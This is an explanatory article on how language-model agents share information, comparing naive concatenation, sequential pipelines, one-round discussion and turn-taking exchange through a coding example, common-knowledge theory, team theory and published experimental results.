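# How Language-Model Agents Share Information: Concatenation, Pipelines, and One-Way and Two-Way Exchange

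## What are the basic ways to connect language-model agents?

A language-model multi-agent system is a group of AI agents that work on one task and may send each other text. A language model is a program that reads text and writes a continuation of it. An *agent* is a language model run in its own *context*, with a role and sometimes tools such as a search engine. The context is all the text the agent can read when it produces its next output: its instructions, the task, the results of its tool calls, its own earlier output and anything other agents have sent. A *message* is text that one agent writes and the surrounding software copies into another agent's context.

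Two agents may run on the same underlying model. They count as two because neither can read the other's context, so one agent learns what the other has found only through a message. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) formalize this in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*. An agent's history grows at each step by one action and one observation, hₜ₊₁ = hₜ ⊕ (αₜ, oₜ), where αₜ is the action, oₜ is what came back and ⊕ means appending. The next action is a function of that history. When the history exceeds the number of tokens (word pieces) the model can take in, the software shortens it.

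A single agent doing the whole task needs no messages. Researchers compare teams against this *single-agent baseline*, preferably giving both the same *budget* of tokens, steps or time. Kim and colleagues point out that a single agent keeps every earlier step in one stream, while a team has to compress its members' findings into messages. Splitting the task therefore needs some justification.

The most obvious reason to connect agents is speed. Two agents that write at the same time finish when the slower one does, and Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Collaboration with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, expect a group of agents to produce a complex codebase faster and more cheaply than one agent could. Another reason is that the material may be too long for one agent's context. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Self-Talk*, describe Chain-of-Agents, a system in which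 each agent summarises what came before and then adds its own part, so that together the agents can process more text than any one of them could hold.

Sometimes the information needed for a task is already split between agents. Chu and Shen (2026), in *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, imagine that one agent's context shows which connector a customer ordered and another's shows which one arrived. Each agent has *private information*, a fact relevant to the task that is in no other agent's context, so neither can determine alone whether the right connector arrived. Designers also often want specialized agents. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model based Multi-Agents*, call specialization the main motivation for using teams to solve problems. In software development, for instance, one agent is instructed to act as a product manager, another as a programmer and another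 as a tester.

### A helper function and a main function

The basic structures are easiest to define with a small example, which Liu and colleagues used when they compared several of them. The task is to write a Python function, `prime_fib(n)`, that returns the n-th number that is both prime and a Fibonacci number (a member of the series 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, in which each number is the sum of the two before it). The first five answers are 2, 3, 5, 13 and 89. A *helper agent* writes an auxiliary function, `aux`, and a *main agent* writes `prime_fib`, which may call `aux`.

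Both agents receive the problem in their prompts. The helper agent is told to write a function that returns useful data for solving it. The main agent is told that it has access to `aux(...)` and must not redefine it. The dots appear literally in the prompt, which doesn't specify what arguments `aux` takes or what it returns. There are at least two sensible ways to divide the work, since `aux` could test whether a number is prime or list Fibonacci numbers. A main function that relies on `aux` works only if both functions are based on the same division.

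In *naive concatenation*, which other papers call parallel or independent generation, both agents write at the same time and a program pastes their two functions into one file. Suppose the helper agent writes an `aux(k)` that returns a list of the first k Fibonacci numbers, while the main agent writes a function that goes through the Fibonacci numbers in order and calls `aux(k)` to check whether k is prime. Python treats any non-empty list as true, so the combined program runs without an error and accepts 1 as the first prime Fibonacci number.

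A *sequential pipeline* runs the agents in a fixed order, and each reads the output of the one before it. The helper agent writes `aux` first. The software then inserts the text of `aux` into the main agent's prompt with an instruction to call it. The *handoff* is what one agent passes to the next, here the code of `aux`. This is *one-way exchange* because information passes only from the helper agent to the main agent. A designer could also reverse the order, so that the main agent writes a call to whatever `aux` would suit it and the helper agent then has to supply that function.

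*One-round discussion* is a *two-way exchange*, meaning that each agent can receive information from the other before the work ends. It starts the same way as naive concatenation. Then the software shows each agent the other's draft, and both write again at the same time. The helper agent now has the main agent's draft of `prime_fib`, which calls `aux`, and the main agent has the helper's draft of `aux`. The final program combines the two second versions, so each agent has adapted its function to a draft that its partner has since replaced. In the examples Liu and colleagues show, the second prompt includes the partner's draft but not the agent's own, though a designer could include both.

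*Turn-taking exchange* is also two-way, but the agents write one after another, and each can use the last message. The helper agent drafts `aux`, the main agent writes `prime_fib` around it, the helper agent revises `aux` after reading how `prime_fib` calls it, and the main agent adjusts `prime_fib`. With only the first two turns, this would be a sequential pipeline, because the helper agent receives nothing back until the third turn.

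The table lists the contents of each agent's context at each step, with two turns per agent for the turn-taking exchange. "Task" stands for the problem and the agent's own instructions.

| Structure | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Model calls in all | Calls one after another | Who writes last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive concatenation | Helper: task. Main: task | – | – | – | 2 | 1 | Both at once |
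| Sequential pipeline | Helper: task | Main: task, finished `aux` | – | – | 2 | 2 | Main agent |
| One-round discussion | Helper: task. Main: task | Helper: task, draft of `prime_fib`. Main: task, draft of `aux` | – | – | 4 | 2 | Both at once |
| Turn-taking exchange | Helper: task | Main: task, draft of `aux` | Helper: task, both drafts | Main: task, both drafts, revised `aux` | 4 | 4 | Main agent |

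The number of calls that must run one after another, which Kim and colleagues call sequential depth, largely determines how long a user waits. The total number of calls matters more for cost. With n agents, naive concatenation takes n calls at depth 1, a pipeline takes n calls at depth n, and one-round discussion takes 2n calls at depth 2. Turn-taking with t turns each takes nt calls at depth nt, which is the linear growth in waiting time that Yan and colleagues describe. These figures assume one model call per turn. An agent with tools may make k calls before passing on its output, which multiplies every figure by k.

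### Five choices that papers often run together

Direction describes which agents can read other agents' output. Researchers usually draw it as a directed graph, called a *topology*, with a point for each agent and arrows between the points. In *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025), an arrow means that one agent's output is visible to another. *Topology Matters* (2025) encodes the same relation as a grid of zeros and ones, with a one wherever one agent observes another's output. In the coding example, naive concatenation has no arrows between the agents, and the pipeline has one, from helper to main. One-round discussion and turn-taking exchange both have two, so their graphs are the same. The graph also doesn't show what the agents send. Frameworks such as LangGraph and CrewAI let a developer declare the topology before the system runs, but *MESA* (2026) notes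 that this specifies only which communications are possible.

Designs also differ in when agents see one another's messages. *ChatEval* (Chan, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a system in which several agents judge the quality of a text, defines these options as rules for what enters each agent's chat history. Under "one-by-one", agents answer in a set order and each receives what the previous speakers said. Under "simultaneous talk", all agents write before reading one another's contributions to that round, which removes the effect of speaking order. In a variant, an extra model summarises each round and the software adds the summary to every agent's history.

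Papers use "synchronous" and "asynchronous" inconsistently. Chan and colleagues describe simultaneous talk as asynchronous, whereas *AgentsNet* (2025) calls a similar arrangement "synchronous". In *AgentsNet*, all agents advance round by round, and in each round an agent exchanges messages only with its immediate neighbours on the graph, so a fact needs at least three rounds to reach an agent three links away. Timing can also be irregular. In *COOP²* (2026), a framework for agents that act together in simulated worlds, a message can arrive while an agent is carrying out a plan. The agent then stops, reads the message, and either resumes the plan or makes a new one.

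Some papers count rounds by the number of exchanges, and others by the number of drafts. The one-round discussion of Liu and colleagues has one exchange between the first and second drafts. *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration* (2026) uses the same schedule with more agents but calls it "two-round full mesh".

The same connection can carry different kinds of messages. The helper agent could send the full code of `aux`, a one-line description of what it returns, or a question about what the main agent needs. In Chu and Shen's connector case, suppose there are two equally likely connector types and each agent sends only its estimate of the chance of a match. Both agents then send 50% whatever they observed, so the exchange adds nothing. If they send the types themselves, they can tell whether the connectors match. Chu and Shen also distinguish one-shot sending, where the agent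 with the information sends it without first hearing what the reader needs, from query and reply, where the reader asks first.

A multi-agent system also needs a way to merge its agents' outputs. Liu and colleagues paste the functions together. Kim and colleagues' independent teams also concatenate their outputs, and nothing in the system compares or checks them. Chan and colleagues take a majority vote when their agents choose between texts and an average when the agents give scores. Other designs keep the last writer's version or have one agent write the final answer from the rest. Voting works only when all agents have answered the same question, so it can't merge a helper function with a main function. *MESA* makes a related distinction between heterogeneous teams, whose agents differ in role, context and tools, and homogeneous teams, whose agents repeat one role for debate and voting.

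### What the common names refer to

Most names in the literature specify only one or two of these choices. Guo and colleagues sort structures into layered, centralized, decentralized and shared message pool, while other authors use bus, star, ring and tree. Some of these terms are synonyms. For example, *Multi-Agent Collaboration Mechanisms* (2025) gives "star" as another word for "centralized".

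| Common name | Who can read whom | Timing | Closest structure for two agents | What the name leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, parallel, non-interactive | No agent reads another | All at once | Naive concatenation | Whether agents write different parts or answer the same question |
| Chain, sequential | Each agent reads the one before it, or all before it | In turn | Sequential pipeline | How far back agents read, and whether anything returns |
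| Debate | Usually everyone reads everyone | At once or in turn | One-round discussion or turn-taking exchange | Number of rounds, and how to merge |
| Star, centralized, hub-and-spoke | A central agent and each outer agent | The centre writes first, last or both | Pipeline or turn-taking exchange | Direction |
| All-to-all, decentralized, full mesh | Everyone reads everyone | At once or in turn | One-round discussion or turn-taking exchange | Timing, rounds and merging |
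| Shared message pool, blackboard | Agents read what others have posted, often filtered by role | Any | Depends on when each agent reads | Timing, and whether agents use what they can read |

Papers use "chain" for different arrangements. In *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*, each agent in a chain reads all the answers given before its own, and every answer goes into a final vote. In *COOP²*, agents in a chain also speak in order, but they broadcast to the team. In *Topology Matters*, agents communicate in both directions along the links, so the chain is not a one-way pipeline.

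The term "star" also doesn't specify whether information flows one way or both ways. In the hub-and-spoke team of *Counterfactual Graph for Multi-Agent LLM Calibration*, the outer agents answer alone, then the hub reads all their answers and writes its own, so information flows only inwards. In *COOP²*, the leader broadcasts first, waits for the followers' responses and then plans, so information flows both ways. Many stars have a *coordinator* at the centre, an agent that assigns work to others and collects their results. Many papers call this agent an orchestrator.

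Debating agents speak one by one by default in *ChatEval* but write simultaneously in the two-round full mesh. They read each other's answers, so the label "non-interactive", which *ST-EVO* (2026) applies to one debate system, fits naive concatenation far better.

With a shared message pool, agents publish messages to a common store and subscribe to the ones that concern their role. In the coding example, the helper agent would post `aux` to the pool. The result is a pipeline if the main agent reads the pool before writing its function, and naive concatenation if it has already written it. A message may have no effect even on an agent that can read it. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a reviewer agent that asked for support for interrupted file transfers and for checks on incomplete files. The tester agent could read this request in the pool but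 added tests for an unrelated square function.

Papers can therefore classify the same system differently. In MetaGPT, agents with job titles write software together. Guo and colleagues classify it as a shared message pool, *ST-EVO* classifies it as a chain, and Yan and colleagues classify it as simultaneous talk with a summariser. The first two labels are compatible, since a pool describes where messages are stored and a chain describes the order of work. Simultaneous talk is harder to reconcile with a chain.

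## What can each agent know when it writes its part?

An agent can use only what is in its context when it writes, so each structure limits how closely one agent's output can depend on the other's. Let x be the task, which both agents can read, and let y₁ and y₂ be the final outputs of agents 1 and 2. A language model can write different text for the same prompt, so p(y₁ | x) is the probability that agent 1 writes y₁ when given x. The joint distribution p(y₁, y₂ | x) gives the probability of each pair of outputs, and a good team puts most of the probability on pairs that work together.

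In naive concatenation the joint distribution is a simple product:

p(y₁, y₂ | x) = p(y₁ | x) p(y₂ | x)

Given the task, the two outputs are independent. *Belief-Conditioned Multi-Agent Actor Critic for Decentralized LLM Collaboration* (Chen, Liu and Amato, 2026) gives the general form for n agents, a product in which each factor depends only on that agent's own history. It then splits each factor into probabilities for single tokens, which depend on the agent's history and the tokens it has already written. An agent can therefore keep its own text consistent as it writes, but it can't keep that text consistent with its partner's unless the software copies the partner's text into its context.

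A sequential pipeline changes the second factor:

p(y₁, y₂ | x) = p(y₁ | x) p(y₂ | x, y₁)

By the chain rule of probability, every joint distribution over two outputs equals a product of this form. If both agents have the same information, a pipeline can therefore represent any dependence between the two parts, including the one a single agent would produce by writing y₁ and then y₂. The structure permits this dependence but doesn't guarantee it, and a main agent that ignores `aux` gains nothing from having it in context.

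The result fails when the agents have different information. Suppose agent 1 sees x₁ and agent 2 sees x₂. The pipeline gives p(y₁ | x₁) p(y₂ | x₂, y₁), so y₁ cannot depend on anything that appears only in x₂. If the requirement that `prime_fib` handle very large numbers appeared only in the main agent's prompt, the helper agent would write `aux` without knowing about the requirement and could not revise the function later.

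In one-round discussion the agents first write drafts d₁ and d₂ in parallel. If each agent then sees both drafts, the joint distribution is a sum over all possible pairs of drafts:

p(y₁, y₂ | x) = Σ p(d₁ | x) p(d₂ | x) p(y₁ | x, d₁, d₂) p(y₂ | x, d₁, d₂)

Neither agent sees the other's final version. The final versions can still be correlated because both agents respond to the same drafts, but they are independent given those drafts.

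In the prompts that Liu and colleagues used, an agent sees its partner's draft but not its own, so even the correlation between the final versions disappears. Agent 1's final version depends on d₂ and agent 2's on d₁, and the agents wrote d₁ and d₂ independently. The sum then splits into two factors, one for each agent, as in naive concatenation. The exchange may still improve each agent's function, for instance by showing the agent a better idea, but it can't make the final `aux` fit the final `prime_fib` any more reliably than two independent choices would.

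Turn-taking exchange adds one factor per message, each conditioned on all earlier messages. If each agent takes two turns, the agents' final versions are the third and fourth messages. The agent that writes last can read its partner's final version, but the partner has to finish without seeing the last message.

### An example with two interfaces

In an invented example, two agents must use the same interface for `aux`, either A (the prime test) or B (the list of Fibonacci numbers). Each agent picks one at random with equal probability, so their choices match half the time under naive concatenation.

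Suppose agent 2 can read agent 1's choice and switches with probability s when its own choice differs. Half the pairs already match, and a fraction s of the rest become matches, so the match rate is 0.5 + 0.5s.

Suppose instead that both agents see both choices and revise at the same time, each switching with probability s after a mismatch. A mismatched pair then matches only if exactly one agent switches, which happens with probability 2s(1 − s). Since half the pairs start mismatched, the overall match rate is 0.5 + s(1 − s).

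| Probability of switching (s) | One agent revises | Both revise at once |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.25 | 62.5% | 68.75% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 75% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 59% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% |

At s = 0.9, both agents switch in 81% of mismatches, which only swaps their choices. If each agent assumes that its partner will stay put, each should always switch, and then they never resolve a mismatch. Simultaneous revision does better than one-way exchange only when s is below 0.5, because when agents are reluctant to switch, it helps that either one can. At s = 0.9, each simultaneous revision resolves only 18% of the remaining mismatches, so the agents need 12 revisions to pass the 95% agreement that one-way exchange reaches after one.

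Taking turns removes the problem. Agent 2 responds to agent 1's choice, so the two match 95% of the time. If agent 2 fails to switch, agent 1 can switch on the next turn, which raises the rate to 99.5%. The designer can also decide in advance that agent 1 always keeps its draft and agent 2 adapts. Both can then revise their code in parallel and still match 95% of the time, or always if agent 2 is certain to switch.

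Agents can follow a shared convention without exchanging messages. If both prompts specify interface B, both agents choose B and the match rate is 100%. Their outputs are still independent in the sense of the formula above, but independence doesn't cause mismatches when both agents are certain to choose B.

Real agents don't choose by tossing a coin, and two copies of one model may favor the same option. If each picks A with probability 0.9, they match 82% of the time without a message or an explicit convention. Only testing can show how far a designer can rely on such shared preferences.

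### When agents have to guess a convention

*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language-model agents guess one another's conventions. In *zero-shot coordination*, independently developed agents must work together without having agreed on anything beforehand. The researchers used small games that each isolate one difficulty, and told the agents that their partners were developed independently.

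In their main game, Cat & Dog, two players share a score. Alice sees either a cat or a dog behind a wall, and Bob has to guess which. A correct guess earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can turn on a light that Bob sees, or leave it off, without losing points. She can also remove the wall, which loses the team 5 points but lets Bob see the animal, so the team ends with 10 − 5 = 5. Either player can end the game, which earns the team 1 point if Alice does it and 0.5 if Bob does.

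If the players share a convention for the light, they score 10 every time. But "on means cat" and "on means dog" are equally good conventions, and if Bob doesn't know which one Alice is using, his guess scores 0 on average. Without an agreed convention, Alice should remove the wall.

Many agents used the light anyway. In one game, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, wrote that there was "no inherent reason to prefer one over the other". It then decided that "on" usually goes with the first option, the cat. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, playing Bob, called "on means dog" the natural convention and guessed wrong.

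The researchers also asked five models to write programs that play both roles, then paired Alice's part of one program with Bob's part of another. Pairs from the same program averaged 9.75 points. Pairs from different models averaged −0.51, and about half of their games ended with a score of zero or less.

Using the same model twice didn't always help. Separately written programs by Gemini 3 Pro averaged 10 together, but those by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 averaged −7.5 because they mostly adopted opposite conventions. Each average rests on only three pairs of programs. Telling agents that their partner was an identical copy didn't help either. As Alice, GPT-5.2 removed the wall in about 75% of cases before it was told this, but in only about 5% afterward. It then turned on the light whichever animal it saw, which gave Bob no information.

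Stronger models were not reliably better at recognizing the problem. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 removed the wall in 0% of trials at low reasoning effort and 74% at high effort. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never removed it in more than 11% of trials, far less often than the older GPT-5.2.

Agents can sometimes coordinate by using the order of names as a convention. In one version of another game, Tiny Hanabi, the first player signals a card numbered 1 or 2 by choosing A or C. The two mappings are equally good, and a safe option guarantees 8 points. Programs written by different models mostly matched A with 1 and C with 2, following alphabetical and numerical order, and averaged 9.53 out of 10. In the original version, only the opposite mapping, A with 2 and C with 1, can reach 10. Some programs chose a mapping based on the payoffs and others used alphabetical order, and the average fell to 6.48. Alphabetical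 order also depends on the language of the prompt. For example, "cat" comes before "dog" in English, but in German *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

Hayler and colleagues then gave all agents a short text that warned them against relying on arbitrary conventions or roles. In Cat & Dog, every pairing of the four models they tested scored exactly 5 with this text. The same text worsened results in games where the players had to agree on something arbitrary. In a ten-round game related to Cat & Dog, players can try a convention and keep it if it works. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, playing with itself, scored 95.8 without the text and 50 with it, because it took the safe option in every round. In another game, two agents must cross a fragile bridge one at a time. The text raised Grok's failure rate from 14% to 30%, as each agent waited for the other to go first.

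A designer who controls both agents has an easier task than these developers, who could agree only on general principles, because the designer can write arbitrary choices into both prompts, such as what `aux` returns or which agent goes first.

### Knowing what the other agent knows

A convention is safest when each agent knows that the other has it too. Suppose a designer puts the interface of `aux` in both prompts but doesn't tell either agent that the other has it. A cautious main agent might then avoid `aux` and write its own version, because it doesn't know that its partner has the same interface.

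Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, give names to such differences. A group has *distributed knowledge* of a fact if someone who knew everything its members know would know the fact. Before Chu and Shen's two agents exchange connector types, for instance, they have distributed knowledge of whether the connectors match, though neither agent knows it. For a fact φ, Eφ means that everyone in the group knows φ, E²φ means that everyone knows that everyone knows φ, and so on. *Common knowledge* is the whole infinite series:

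Cφ = Eφ and E²φ and E³φ and so on

A classic puzzle shows that a higher level can change what people can work out. Two children, Ann and Ben, both have mud on their foreheads, and each can see only the other's. Both know that at least one child is muddy. But Ann doesn't know that Ben knows this, because her own forehead might be clean, in which case Ben would see no mud. Their father announces that at least one of them is muddy and asks each child whether they can prove that they are muddy. Both answer no. Ann can then reason that if her forehead were clean, Ben would have seen no mud and answered yes, so she must be muddy. Ben reasons the same way, and when the father asks again, both answer yes.

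The father's announcement helped because each child heard it and knew that the other had heard it, even though it told them nothing new about the mud. Halpern and Moses point out that telling each child privately would not have helped. For agents, the equivalent of a public announcement is an instruction in both prompts, along with a statement that both agents have received it.

Each message raises the agents' knowledge by one level. When the helper agent in a pipeline hands over `aux`, it gets no reply, so it cannot know whether the main agent understood the function. This usually does no harm, because the main agent can use `aux` whether or not the helper knows that it will. It does matter when each agent should act only if the other acts too. Suppose the agents are considering switching a working program from interface A to interface B. If only one agent switches, the program breaks.

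The *coordinated-attack problem* has the same structure. Two generals are on opposite hills. They win if they attack together, but if one attacks alone, that general's division is defeated. They start without a plan and can communicate only through a messenger, whom the enemy may capture. General A proposes an attack at dawn. A doesn't know whether the message has arrived, so B sends back an acknowledgement. B now doesn't know whether the acknowledgement has arrived, and without it A won't attack. A could acknowledge the acknowledgement, but then A wouldn't know whether that message had arrived.

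No number of messages is enough, as a proof by induction shows. Zero messages are not enough, because B then doesn't know of the plan. Suppose k messages are not enough but k + 1 are. The general who sends the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrives. Since the generals must always attack together, the other general has to attack even if the message doesn't arrive. The last message is therefore unnecessary and k messages are enough, which contradicts the assumption.

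Halpern and Moses prove that the generals can attack only if the attack is common knowledge between them, and that when delivery isn't guaranteed, messages cannot make anything common knowledge that wouldn't have become so anyway. A protocol that never lets one general attack alone therefore never lets either attack. They add that a protocol can still make a joint attack highly probable, given suitable assumptions about how often messages arrive.

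Agent software seldom loses messages, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to most teams. But reliable delivery isn't always enough for common knowledge. If a message may arrive either at once or after ε seconds, and the agents have no common clock, each further level of "A knows that B knows" takes another ε seconds. Common knowledge requires infinitely many levels, so the agents never reach it. A common clock and a timestamp on each message solve this. In one-round discussion, the rounds serve as the clock. If both prompts explain that the software shows each agent the other's draft before the second round, both agents can assume the drafts were delivered. Shared memory also helps. Halpern and Moses observe that when processors base their knowledge on the contents of one common memory, all the levels coincide.

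A shared message pool resembles this only if every agent reads the whole pool, and software can't guarantee that an agent will understand and use what it reads. For example, the tester agent could read a request about file transfers but wrote tests for a square function. A reply that restates the interface gives the sender some evidence that the receiver understood it, which the sender in a pipeline never gets. For the change from interface A to B, a designer can avoid the problem by letting one agent edit both functions, or by having the software accept both edits or neither.

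### Free information cannot hurt an ideal team

Simultaneous revision can leave so many mismatches that some teams might seem better off with less information. Team theory, which the economist Jacob Marschak introduced and then developed with Roy Radner, shows when less information can and can't help. In *Elements for a Theory of Teams*, Marschak (1955) aimed to analyze organizations using decision theory. He defined a team as a group of people who share a goal but control different decisions and have different information.

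Let w be the unknown facts that matter to the task, and let z₁ and z₂ be what the two members observe. Each member follows a rule, r₁ or r₂, that turns its observation into an action, and u is the team's payoff. The value of the team's information is the best average payoff that any pair of rules achieves:

V = max over r₁ and r₂ of E[u(r₁(z₁), r₂(z₂), w)]

If member 2 also receives a message m, and nothing is deducted from V for sending it, V cannot fall. Member 2's rule can now depend on both z₂ and m, but member 2 can also ignore m, so every old rule is still available and the team is choosing the best from a larger set. The same argument applies to extra information for member 1, or for both.

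The statistician David Blackwell proved a related theorem for cases where neither source of information simply contains the other. *Multi-agent decision making* (Zhang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses it to analyze teams of language models. One source is a *garbling* of another if someone could produce its signals from the other's, perhaps with added noise, without looking at the facts. Blackwell showed that a single decision-maker who uses information optimally does at least as well with the original as with the garbling in every decision problem. Conversely, if one source is at least as good in every problem, the other must be a garbling of it.

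In the connector case, the uninformative 50% estimate is a garbling of the connector type. Suppose the receiver earns 1 point for deciding correctly whether the two connectors match. It averages 1 point if it is given the connector type, but 0.5 if it is given only the estimate.

*Zero-Sum Games involving Teams against Teams* (2022) extends Blackwell's comparison to a broad class of team problems. One arrangement of information is at least as good as a second in all of these problems exactly when the second is a garbling of the first for each player, where the players' noise may come from a common source. This result depends on the players sharing a goal. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) notes that Blackwell's result does not carry over directly to strategic interactions in general.

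Zhang and colleagues apply the theorem to voting and debate. Both procedures compute an answer from what the agents privately know, so the result is a garbling of the agents' pooled knowledge. An ideal decision-maker would therefore do at least as well with the pooled knowledge as with the outcome of a vote or debate. This doesn't show, however, that agents would do better without debating.

The team argument implies that when agents have the same information, an ideal team using naive concatenation would do as well as one using any other structure. Given x, at least one pair of outputs has the highest expected payoff, and the team could have agent 1 always write the first half of that pair and agent 2 the second half, without communicating. Real agents still benefit from messages because they may not settle on the same good pair, and because reading a partner's function takes less work than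 predicting it.

These arguments compare the best results teams could achieve. *Signaling and mediation in games with common interests* (Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya, 2010) likewise ranks arrangements of information by the highest payoff each makes possible under a given solution concept. Actual agents may fall well short of that payoff. If extra communication makes a cooperative team do worse, the cause must be the resources it uses, the agents' misuse of it, or a bad fixed procedure.

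Sharing information uses tokens, adds waiting time and takes up space in the context, none of which applies to the ideal team. An agent can also misuse what it receives, such as by accepting a partner's mistake or giving up a correct answer.

The interface example shows how a bad procedure does harm. When only agent 2 revises, with s = 0.9, the match rate is 95%. If the designer also shows agent 1 its partner's choice and lets it revise at the same time by the same rule, the match rate falls to 59%, even though agent 1 has more information. An ideal team would have agent 1 ignore its partner's choice.

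Using the light in Cat & Dog also doesn't lower the score. A team could ignore the light, remove the wall, and be sure of 5 points. But the programs written by different models used the light to send signals that their partners misread, and they averaged less than zero points.

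## Which structure did best when all were tried on the same tasks?

Liu and colleagues ran naive concatenation, a sequential pipeline and one-round discussion on the same tasks with the same models. The pipeline did best at coding and at writing introductions to papers. On summaries, all three scored about the same. A larger model working alone passed more coding tests than any of these teams. But on one set of problems, two small agents that had trained together did better than the larger model without exchanging messages.

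### Writing a program

Both coding agents run on Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, which has 3 billion parameters. As in the `prime_fib` example, one agent writes `aux` and the other writes the main function. The problems come from HumanEval, a set of 164 handwritten Python exercises with unit tests that run the finished function and check its results. Some exercises, such as finding the length of a string, are too small to divide. Liu and colleagues therefore built a second set, CoopHumanEval, which combines HumanEval problems that two agents can sensibly share with some new problems.

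The single-agent baseline is Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, which writes the whole function alone and has slightly more parameters than the two smaller models combined. Liu and colleagues also tested this model after further training (fine-tuning) on similar problems.

Scoring has four levels. The first requires both functions to be present, and the second requires the combined file to parse as Python. The third awards points in proportion to the unit tests the program passes. The fourth adds a cooperation bonus if the main function calls `aux`, and a larger one if the main function does more than pass on what `aux` returns. Scoring stops if the main function is missing, the file has a syntax error, or every test fails. The total score is called the *return*. In the table, each pair of figures gives HumanEval first and CoopHumanEval second.

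| Method | Tests passed (%) | Cooperation (%) | Return (%) | Response time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single 7B model | 64.8 / 63.4 | – | – | 1.6 / 1.4 |
| Single 7B model, fine-tuned | 65.6 / 66.7 | – | – | 1.6 / 1.4 |
| Naive concatenation | 42.5 / 40.1 | 22.7 / 24.0 | 53.9 / 54.3 | 1.1 / 1.1 |
| Sequential pipeline | 56.4 / 55.2 | 35.1 / 35.2 | 63.1 / 62.5 | 2.2 / 2.0 |
| One-round discussion | 41.2 / 41.9 | 30.2 / 34.8 | 57.5 / 59.5 | 2.8 / 2.8 |

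Letting the main agent read `aux` before writing raised the share of passed tests by 14 points on HumanEval and 15 on CoopHumanEval. Discussion passed about as many tests as concatenation, with slightly fewer on one set and slightly more on the other. The paper doesn't report how much these scores varied between runs. Discussion still earned a higher return than concatenation because its main functions received more of the cooperation bonus.

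The pipeline took twice as long as concatenation. It was also slower than the single 7B model and passed fewer tests. Its remaining advantage is that no machine has to hold a model larger than 3 billion parameters.

Liu and colleagues didn't test a single 3B agent writing the whole function, which would have been a useful baseline. The prompt lets the main agent ignore `aux`, so the main agent may have passed some tests without using the helper's work. We therefore can't tell from the results whether the pair does better than the main agent would alone.

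### Why discussion lost to the pipeline

Liu and colleagues attribute the weakness of concatenation to the main agent guessing wrongly what `aux` does. The gain from reading `aux` fits this explanation. But `aux` is also a partial solution to the problem, so reading it could help the main agent even if it never called the function. The paper doesn't report how many programs failed because of a mismatched call, a count that would separate these two effects.

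They explain the pipeline's result by saying that the main agent can notice weaknesses in `aux` and write a backup. Their example is a function that returns the larger of two values, which may be numbers or strings. The helper's `aux` converts only its first argument to a number and crashes if the second is a string. The main function tries `aux` and runs its own code if the call fails. However, the agents that wrote this program had trained together and never saw each other's code, so the example shows that a backup can work, but not how often untrained agents in a pipeline write one.

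By their account, discussion fails because each agent adapts to a draft that its partner then replaces. The experiment comes close to testing this directly. In the second round, the main agent reads the helper's first draft of `aux`, as it does in the pipeline. Combining the new main function with that draft would have made the result a pipeline, but the software used the helper's rewritten `aux`, and the team's pass rate was 13 to 15 points lower than the pipeline's. The prompts also differ slightly (the pipeline's main agent is told that it should call `aux`, while the one in discussion is told that it already called it), but the helper's rewriting is the main difference.

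When each agent saw only its partner's draft, the share of passed tests was nearly the same as in concatenation. The earlier derivation predicts this, because the two final versions are as independent as in concatenation.

Liu and colleagues also generated 15 programs for each problem and calculated pass@k, the chance that at least one of k programs passes every test. On HumanEval, discussion catches up with the pipeline at k = 5, where both reach 61.3%. On CoopHumanEval, the pipeline stays ahead of discussion, 81.5% to 68.8%, and overtakes the single 7B model, which reaches 75.0%.

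Ten attempts by concatenation, run one after another, take about 11 seconds, and so do five by the pipeline on HumanEval. In that time, concatenation solves 64.5% of the HumanEval problems and the pipeline solves 61.3%. In the same comparison on CoopHumanEval, the pipeline solves 81.5% and concatenation 68.8%. Repeated attempts are useful only if something, such as a set of unit tests, can identify the correct program.

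The test sets were probably small. Most of the pass@k figures are multiples of 1/31 for HumanEval and of 1/16 for CoopHumanEval, which suggests 31 and 16 test problems. If so, the pipeline's lead over the single model at k = 5 on CoopHumanEval is about one problem.

### Writing summaries and introductions

For the writing tasks, Liu and colleagues compared two copies of Qwen3-1.7B with a single Qwen3-4B. In the summary task, both agents read the same Reddit post, and one writes a short summary and the other a detailed one. In the introduction task, both read the abstract of a scientific paper. One writes about the background and the other about the method, and each prompt includes a description of what the other agent will cover.

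A formula scores the texts on three measures:

- **Structure** compares lengths and the number of different words. A detailed summary gets full marks for length if it is 1.6 to 3.2 times as long as the short one. The second part of an introduction should be 1.0 to 1.3 times as long as the first.
- **Consistency** is the number of different words that appear in both texts, divided by the number that appear in either. Scores stop rising at 3% for summaries and 23% for introductions.
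- **Coherence** counts how many kinds of transition words the texts contain, such as words that introduce an example or a contrast.

Nothing in the formula checks whether a summary is accurate.

| Method | Return, summaries (%) | Return, introductions (%) | Structure, introductions (%) | Consistency, introductions (%) | Response time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single 4B model | 36.7 | 44.9 | 51.2 | 87.2 | 6.5–6.6 |
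| Naive concatenation | 23.2 | 59.6 | 71.5 | 64.2 | 2.1 |
| Sequential pipeline | 21.7 | 87.7 | 92.4 | 97.8 | 4.3 |
| One-round discussion | 22.3 | 76.6 | 84.6 | 71.8 | 4.3 |

Communication did not help on summaries, where the three teams' returns were within 1.5 points of each other. The main problem was length. Liu and colleagues point out that two copies of one model tend to write texts of similar length, which happens to suit the introductions but not the summaries. The agents were told to write a "brief" summary and a "detailed" one but were not given the target length ratio, so they could not share it with each other.

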